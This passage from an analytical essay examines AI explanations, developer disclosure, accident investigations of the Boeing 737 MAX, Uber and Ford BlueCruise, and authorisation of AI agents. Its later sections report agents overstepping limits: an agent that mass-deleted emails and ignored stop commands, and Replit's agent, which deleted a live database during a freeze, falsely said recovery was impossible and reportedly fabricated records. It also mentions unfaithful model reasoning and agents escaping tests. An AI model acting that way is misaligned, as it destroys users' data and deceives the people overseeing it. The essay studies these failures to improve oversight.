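Transparency may also matter for reasons that do not depend on accuracy. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them so that they can plan around those rules and object when officials misapply them. On this view, a man whose disability payment has been stopped is entitled to know why, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than any official would and making it readable would increase its mistakes.

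This argument is convincing for benefits and prison sentences but less so for medical scans. A patient with a shadow on her lung mostly wants to know whether it is cancer, and she would be unwise to choose a less accurate test because it gave reasons. Whether she has a tumour does not depend on anyone's ability to explain it, but a claimant is entitled to money because certain reasons apply to him. If the office cannot state those reasons, it has not shown him that its decision was right. Officials often invent their reasons afterwards, as London could point out, but a claimant can still check a stated reason against the rules and appeal if it is false.

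European data protection law gives people some right to such reasons. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data in a form the customer could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

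### Do explanations help people catch errors?

For the reviewer, an explanation is useful only if it helps her tell the software's wrong decisions from its right ones. Her overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, and explanations make people accept its right and wrong outputs more often by the same amount, *d*. Their accuracy then changes by

*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = (2*p* − 1) × *d*.

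If the system is right 75% of the time and explanations make people agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 5 points. They accept more of the system's errors than before, even though the higher accuracy makes it look as though they have learned something.

Experiments therefore have to count responses to right and wrong outputs separately. Gagan Bansal and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Three recent experiments with members of the public used language models, which write much more fluent explanations.

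*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths problems too hard for them and asked whether the AI's answer was correct. Some participants also saw the AI's reasoning trace, the text a model generates before it answers.

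| Experiment | Right answers accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Palod and colleagues (reasoning trace) | 61% → 76% | 53% → 55% |

The figures for wrong answers in the last two rows are calculated from other rates in the papers. In all three experiments, people who were given explanations accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations may have helped people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones. But the difference in Mishra and colleagues' experiment could easily have been chance, and Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each group.

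Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people trusted the overall advice more, although the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Across the experiment, people overrode good advice about twice as often as bad advice. No group averaged more than 67% correct, while accepting all the advice would have given an expected score of 75%.

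Some kinds of support seem to work better. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources without any explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, though most participants never clicked one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, against 83% for consistent explanations). One such explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, the experiment used questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so the wrong answers were unusually tempting.

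Palod and colleagues got their best results by giving people arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Participants then accepted about 47% of wrong answers, compared with 53% when they saw no explanation. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the difference is about six judgements, too few to rely on. Palod and colleagues also claim that reasoning traces increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation did worst, with 47% of its accepted answers wrong.

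In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built on relevant parts of the evidence made people neither more nor less likely to follow wrong advice, compared with no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people rated the explanations as more helpful than none, so an explanation can seem helpful without making people less likely to follow wrong advice.

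### Explanations for doctors

Professionals may do better, since they know enough to spot a bad argument. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three outputs from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

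This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it is hard to interpret. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got slightly better advice. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% with the standard output, so it is doubtful that the reasoning helped them catch errors.

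Other medical studies found small benefits or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%, though 20 of them did worse. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

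One plausible reason for these mixed results is that explanations help when they are easy to check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, proposes this as a hypothesis. A radiologist can quickly see whether there is anything in a marked area on a mammogram, but to check a well-written argument for a rare disease, she has to redo much of the diagnosis. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites similar earlier findings, including that people check an answer only when checking takes little effort.

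The benefits office could use software that shows the reviewer the bank entry behind a refusal, so she can confirm the entry in seconds. Three polished paragraphs about the claimant's circumstances would take her longer to check and might only make her more confident.

### What developers disclose

Disclosure does not depend on a reviewer catching problems as they happen, but developers disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores large AI developers on 100 questions about their data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. In the 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had made some of the questions more demanding, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive companies had become.

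Developers disclose even less about the safety of AI agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which university researchers published in February 2026, examined 30 agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its invoices therefore often has no safety results to read.

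These indices measure what companies publish, not how safe their products are, so a developer could score highly by openly describing a dangerous model. But without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell a well-tested product from an untested one, and a company that pays for thorough testing gains little over one that does not. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to give technical documentation to companies that build on the models. This should help most with secrecy. It helps less when a hospital lacks the expertise to read the documents, and not at all when a model is too complex for anyone to understand.

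### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many language models now generate pages of reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be a reliable explanation or log of how the model reached its answer. In some experiments, researchers slipped a hint into a question and found that the model changed its answer to match the hint, then produced reasoning that never mentioned it. Palod and colleagues cite other work in which answers could be correct even when the reasoning text made no sense. They also note that the leading companies show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning rather than the original text.

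The reasoning a model writes out has some value. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes tasks that a model can do only by writing out the steps from simpler tasks that it can do without them. The written steps are more reliable on the harder tasks because the model needs them to reach its answer. On the simpler tasks, such as recognising an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, writing out reasons is a learned habit that may disappear as developers change their models.

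An agent's written reasoning is more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. If the agent describes a plan to delete files it was supposed to keep, someone should stop the agent, but reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that the next action will be harmless.

### Trained judgement as a remedy

People who cannot see how an autonomous system works might still learn when not to use it. Wood and Rebera propose that users of opaque systems should have trained practical judgement, an experienced person's ability to see what matters in a situation without relying on a rule. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier, but a good officer may see that the soldier is bathing in a river and question whether anyone should shoot him.

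They start from the view that users should not deploy an opaque system by default. They treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and overload deplete. A commander should hand over a task only if she expects to run out of judgement otherwise, and if no subordinate or more predictable system could do it. The less she understands the system, the more tightly she should limit where and when it runs. Her superiors should keep it away from officers who lack the character or experience for these decisions. Users would also get to know a particular system over time, much as a skilled handler gets to know an animal.

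Under this approach, people use their judgement mainly before the machine acts, when they still have time to think. They also leave the machine unused unless they have a reason to use it. Wood and Rebera present it as one layer of protection alongside technical measures and rules.

However, they give no experimental evidence that such training works, and there is reason to doubt that it would work for these machines. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can trust experts' intuition only if the experts work in an environment regular enough to learn from and get good feedback on their mistakes. A commander may use a weapon a few times and never find out whom it hit. Frequently retraining the weapon makes this worse, just as a handler would learn little about her dog if someone replaced it every month.

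Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource, so the commander hands tasks to the opaque system when she is busiest, which is when she is least able to supervise it. To prevent people from losing their skills, they also say that anyone who delegates should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise she delegated too much. This would leave her with very little for a late emergency.

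Another objection is that the proposal shifts the burden from the maker to the user. If the weapon kills the wrong people, the manufacturer can say that it worked as designed and that the commander should have known better than to use it there. On Wood and Rebera's account, nobody can reduce good judgement to rules, so the commander has no checklist to show that she exercised it. After a disaster, it will seem obvious that she did not, which would make her an ideal moral crumple zone.

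Wood and Rebera can reply that their default gives her a reason to refuse, and that responsibility may be redistributed but never disappears. But refusing protects her only if her superiors accept her refusal, and she has little choice if the army has bought no other system. She also needs to know what mistakes the system tends to make before she can set sensible limits on it, and Wood and Rebera say that someone who lacks this minimal understanding should not deploy it. She can rarely discover these mistakes on her own, whereas the manufacturer can run thousands of tests. Armies and hospitals that want to rely on their users' judgement should therefore refuse to buy any system that comes without a tested account of the conditions in which it fails.

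## Could the makers have foreseen the harm? Evidence from accident investigations

A buyer who demands a tested account of how a system fails assumes that its maker has one. After a fatal accident, investigators can often check whether it did, because they can read the maker's emails and test results and recover data from the wreckage. Investigations of accidents involving an airliner, a test car and a family SUV show in some detail what the makers knew, what they left for people to do, and who got the blame.

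### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing much too steeply upwards. Software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the new model handle like older 737s, responded by pushing the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

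The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. This was less dangerous in the original design, because MCAS also needed to detect high g-force before it would act, and it could move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One engineer had already emailed colleagues in December 2015 to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

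Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup, and its safety assessment assumed that they would react within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic, according to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Boeing had tested how pilots coped when the nose went down but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this. On the flights that crashed, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude.

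The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA agreed, though the officials responsible did not know how powerful the software had become. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

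The hazard was known before the second 737 MAX crash. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened in March 2019.

Early criticism focused on the pilots and airlines, and some of it was fair. Lion Air had fitted a badly calibrated sensor, and a different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the crash by switching off the motor that moves the tail surface. Later investigations put much more of the blame on Boeing. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company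 at the government's request.

MCAS was not a learning system, and any competent engineer could have understood it. The pilots could not predict what it would do because Boeing had not told them about it. The case is therefore good evidence about secrecy but has little bearing on Matthias's argument about machines that even their makers cannot predict.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's software comes closer to the machines Matthias had in mind. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving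 into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

The software identified a bicycle in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the collision. Because the software raised so many false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to give the operator time to check and take over. The delay used up nearly all the remaining time. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In simulations that the NTSB reported, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

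The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Investigators concluded that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in late 2017. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Five days before the crash, according to the news site The Information, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues to warn that test cars had suffered damage almost every other day in February.

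Nobody at Uber could have predicted the exact sequence of labels the software would give to a woman with a bicycle. But the company knew that the software sometimes misidentified what was in front of the car, which was why it had both the delay and the operator.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It listed Uber's poor risk management, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, as a contributing factor. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. But Vasquez, the operator, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have done her job and did not. Still, Uber had made one bored person the main protection against software it knew to be unreliable, and none of its managers had to answer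 for that in court.

### How BlueCruise divides the driving

Ford sells BlueCruise to the public, and the evidence about it is more recent and more detailed. It comes mainly from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), which covers two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise's hands-free mode drove into a stopped vehicle at night.

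BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so the driver still has to supervise it. Its hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has approved, at up to 80 mph. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car slows down. But the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera registers a look at the road, even one of only 0.2 seconds.

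The car can brake for an obstacle through either adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, or automatic emergency braking. Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it needs the highest level of confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

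Ford was therefore offering hands-free driving in conditions where the car would probably not brake for a vehicle stopped in its lane. The owner's manual said the driver must watch the road at all times and warned that the car might not detect unlit vehicles at night. It did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph.

### The San Antonio crash

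On 24 February 2024 a Ford heading for Houston at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself had braked or steered away. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

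The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he alternated between looking at the screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). He looked at the road for one second in total, in glances too short for him to see that the Honda was not moving. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". However, each glance was long enough to restart the timer, and the monitoring system recorded him as attentive.

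The NTSB compares Ford's monitor with the standard that Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, sets for its top ratings:

| | Ford's monitor | Euro NCAP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| First warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, up to 10 seconds in any 30 |
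| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Could pass as attention | Monitor must detect it |

The NTSB estimates that the driver spent 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash looking away, so a car that met the European standard would probably have given him an extra warning. That warning may not have saved the man in the Honda, because the Ford had already warned its driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he looked up and soon looked away again. The standard also requires a longer look at the road to restart the count, which might have helped more than another chime.

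The version of the standard that the NTSB cites dates from October 2025, so it would be unfair to judge a 2022 car by it. But researchers had published evidence by 2019 that the pattern of a driver's glances reveals distraction better than any single glance, so the idea was available when Ford designed the monitor.

### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford with a 23-year-old woman at the wheel hit a Hyundai on Interstate 95 at 72.4 mph. The speed limit was 45 mph because of roadworks. The Hyundai's driver had stopped in the left lane to help a man whose Toyota had broken down. The Toyota's driver was standing in the road and the Hyundai's driver was getting out of his car, and both died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have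 impaired her further.

The monitor recorded the driver's gaze as being on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. Its one photograph, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a volunteer in another Mach-E look at a phone held in the same position, and the monitor recorded his gaze as being on the windscreen every time. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it tracks where the eyes point but cannot detect a phone between the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators never got access to the driver's phone, so they could conclude only that she was probably using it.

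The car's sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the crash, but with a confidence level of 0, and emergency braking requires a level of 5. The software requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

The Ford also had a feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed to match, but BlueCruise could run without it. The driver was evidently not using it, because it lets drivers exceed the limit by no more than 20 mph and she was exceeding it by 27. Even with it on, the car could have driven through the roadworks at 65 mph. At the 45 mph limit, the road's geometry would have given her nearly eight seconds' view of the Hyundai instead of about five. A car ahead of her that swerved around the stopped vehicles blocked her view for an unknown part of that time. The NTSB also thinks the Ford's warnings and brakes would have been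 more likely to help at 45 mph.

The NTSB criticises Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is in use. This is a reasonable criticism of the design, but it does not explain either crash, because both drivers had left emergency braking switched on.

### What Ford knew beforehand

The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, when the company was developing BlueCruise. In Ford's research, some drivers misunderstood features, stopped paying attention to the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80% of participants in an early trial with a rival General Motors system missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and that more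 than half in Ford's 2019 studies pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the car would correct itself if it drifted out of its lane.

Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts, and that neither its research nor customers' comments since the launch suggest that drivers are confused. Even if Ford is right, confusion is only part of the problem. The San Antonio driver had put nearly 12,000 miles on his car, and the NTSB concluded that he understood BlueCruise and its limits, but he still relied on it too much. The NTSB had found the same kind of overreliance in four earlier Tesla crashes and had published those findings by 2020, the year before BlueCruise went on sale.

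Ford knew that the car might not brake for a stopped vehicle, and it had good reason to expect that some drivers would not be watching the road. It could therefore have foreseen a crash like the one in San Antonio. Porter would probably count the crash as a harm within the limits the makers had accepted.

Ford can fairly reply that it foresaw inattention and therefore installed the camera and limited the hands-free mode to approved roads. The NTSB credits it for both precautions, which some earlier systems lacked. The dispute is whether they were good enough. Ford could have made its monitor count repeated glances, which would have cost very little in a car that already had the camera. It could also have capped the hands-free mode at 65 mph, the speed above which the cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles. The cap would have made the mode less attractive to customers, and a car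 doing 65 where everyone else does 75 also creates some danger.

### How much of the blame belongs to the drivers

In both crashes the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In San Antonio it listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3, which may be why he had stopped there. In Philadelphia the contributing factors were the Ford driver's speed and the weak link between BlueCruise and the car's speed-limit feature. Prosecutors charged her with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. A drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit might well have hit the same two men in a car with no automation, so this crash is much weaker evidence against Ford than the one in San Antonio.

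Skores's *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* quotes Ford's reply that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This seems to be true, but the NTSB had not claimed otherwise. The timer restarted after a fifth of a second, and the cruise control did not respond to the Honda, because Ford had programmed them to work that way. In product liability terms, Ford's reply rules out a manufacturing defect but not a design defect.

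"Probable cause" is also less of a verdict on the driver than it sounds. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. All six of its new recommendations are for Ford and the government, and it doubts that more warnings to drivers would achieve much.

### Missing crash data

The NTSB could reconstruct this much only because Ford had chosen to record it. No federal rule requires a carmaker to record whether a Level 2 system was on before a crash. In San Antonio the module that stores most of BlueCruise's data recorded nothing about the collision. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but police video shows its hazard lights flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia the same module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. Neither car recorded whether the speed-limit feature was on. Investigators needed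 Ford's help and a special tool from the camera's supplier to read the data that did exist.

Ford's staff did not learn of the San Antonio crash until two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. They learned of the other crash after a month, when the NTSB called to ask about it.

These gaps distort the national figures. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but only once they know about them. Between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35 and nine other companies reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars sent back. Ford's cars also sent data, but it didn't show whether the airbags had inflated. Much of the difference between the companies may therefore reflect how many crashes they detect rather than how dangerous their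 cars are, and a company that improves its crash detection will appear less safe.

The European Union has required recorders that capture the state of a car's safety systems since July 2022 for new models and since July 2024 for all new cars. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider similar requirements in the United States. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require both recording and automatic notification of the manufacturer. Until NHTSA does so, manufacturers decide what evidence will exist if someone later accuses them of causing a death.

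### Perrow and Leveson on whether accidents are inevitable

People at all three companies had some warning of the hazard, so better management might have prevented the deaths. For certain technologies, though, the sociologist Charles Perrow thought good management could not be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow at the time, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, and he concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

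The engineer Nancy Leveson disagrees, arguing in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents happen because people fail to control hazards. Someone has to identify each hazard and set a limit, for example that a car must not hit a stationary vehicle. Designers, managers, regulators and operators then each need the means to enforce that limit and accurate information about whether it is holding. One of her examples is a US Navy safety programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Submarines are complex and leave little room for error, but the navy has not lost one that it had certified under the programme.

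Boeing's repair of the 737 MAX counts against explaining the crashes as Perrow's kind of accident, in which failures interact in a way that nobody imagined. The crashes do resemble one, because a single bad sensor set off several misleading warnings at once, and MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, was there to make the aircraft easier to handle. But Boeing did not need to discover anything new to fix it. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. After the Tempe crash, Uber likewise put a second person back in its cars and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. In the case of BlueCruise, the hazard was a stopped car in the lane ahead. This is one of the three standard situations in which safety organisations test automatic braking, so it is hard to call it an interaction that nobody imagined.

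The three cases therefore favour Leveson's theory, but it has an unfair advantage because after any accident somebody can name a control that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether the company knew of the hazard and had a workable control before the accident. Boeing and Uber clearly met both conditions. Ford knew of the hazard and could have built a better driver monitor, but the sensors of the time may not have been able to detect a stopped car reliably at 75 mph in the dark.

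Automatic braking will have to improve by September 2029, when a federal standard will start requiring most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to start braking for one at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

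Perrow attributed many accidents to ordinary mismanagement and did not claim that most were inevitable. He also wanted to know why organisations leave known hazards alone, a question that adds to Leveson's work. Boeing wanted to spare its customers the cost of training, and Ford wanted a car that would not brake for road signs. A company is unlikely to adopt a control that works against such aims unless someone outside the company can require it, and the United States had no standard for driver monitoring.

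### The journeys nobody investigates

Perrow and Leveson both rely heavily on disasters, as does anyone who learns about these systems from accident reports. The NTSB does not investigate a driver who looks at charging directions for four seconds out of five but doesn't crash because the road is empty. There may be many such drivers every night, and without knowing how many, nobody can work out from two crashes how much the 0.2-second rule increased the danger.

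Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's drivers have now covered that distance. At the average American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a billion miles would result in roughly 11 deaths. Motorways are safer than other roads, so a fairer figure might be nearer half that. The two crashes killed three people, and Ford had reported one other fatal crash by the end of 2025. On these figures, BlueCruise could easily be no more dangerous than ordinary driving. But Ford may not have heard about every crash, and people use the hands-free mode in fairly new cars on roads that suit it. Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but the concern is about drivers who don't.

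A better method is to compare similar cars with and without the system. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that did this for Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019. Cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The study covered older systems, but if its result also holds for BlueCruise, the main benefit is the driver's comfort. Somebody stopped on the road ahead would bear any extra risk the system creates without benefiting from it, and on Porter's account the makers would find that hard to justify.

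The same lack of information makes it difficult to judge Ford's decision that the cruise control should ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Investigations of crashes that happened show the harm this decision can do, but not how many people would have died if Fords had braked suddenly for bridges and road signs. The reports establish that Ford could have foreseen this kind of accident. Outsiders would need Ford's data on false alarms to decide whether it balanced the two risks reasonably, and the NTSB's report does not include those data.

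## Who is in control when a software agent acts on its own?

The Ford driver in San Antonio was in the car when it hit the Honda, but someone who gives a job to a software agent may be in a meeting while it works. The agent may take hundreds of steps before she looks at the result. She has agreed to the job, but often nobody has agreed to the combined effect of those steps.

### Tasks, operations and outcomes

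In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) separates three levels at which people might authorise an agent's actions: the task, the operation and the outcome. Users authorise a task, which they describe in ordinary language. Permissions cover single operations, such as running a command or changing a file. Harm appears in the outcome, the combined result of all the operations. Someone reading a log might see that a user approved 47 operations but not where they were leading. Huang points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not specify at which level oversight must work.

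Suppose an office agent is allowed to read the payroll file because it prepares payslips, and to send emails because it delivers them. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they allow the agent to send everyone's salary to the wrong mailing list. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, and no manager will think through them all. Approving each step separately may not help either, because even an alert reviewer could miss a harmful email that looks like all the others.

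Instructions in ordinary language are also weaker than they seem. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to shut the program down by hand. Her commands were only more text for the model to process, whereas a proper stop button cuts off the program's access whatever the model does with the text.

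### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin had written his main restrictions in capital letters. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive about the tool at the end of the eighth day and discovered the deletion on the ninth.

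The agent then reported that Lemkin could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounts on a software blog.

Most of the evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own messages, and the accounts differ on why the agent made up data. Huang writes that it invented 4,000 user records to cover up the damage. NDTV reports Lemkin's complaint that the tool had been using fake data to cover up bugs, which might have been unrelated to the deletion. The agent's "confession" does not settle this, because it may be no more reliable than a model's written reasoning.

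A different design could have prevented the damage, or most of it, at each level:

- At the task level, Lemkin could only ask for a freeze in words. Replit could have given him a switch that made the database read-only until he turned it off.
- At the operation level, an agent that was still building the application had permission to delete live data. If it had been able to reach only a test copy, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value.
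- At the outcome level, the software could have paused before any large, irreversible change and shown Lemkin how many records would disappear. It could also have told him, independently of the agent, that a backup existed.

The rollback feature covered database changes, according to a description from Replit quoted in The Stack, so some protection was already in place. It nearly went unused because Lemkin's information about it came from the agent that had caused the damage.

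Huang thinks the harm came from a series of steps that each looked plausible, with no single action that should have triggered a hard stop, but this doesn't seem right for the deletion itself. Wiping a live database during a freeze is one operation, and denying a single permission would have prevented it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apparently saw it this way too. He said the deletion "should never be possible", and over the following weekend his company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Replit started so quickly that the safer design seems to have been feasible beforehand.

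### Agents that got out of their tests

Huang's diagnosis better fits the incidents of 2026, in which AI developers' own agents reached the systems of organisations that were not involved in the developers' tests.

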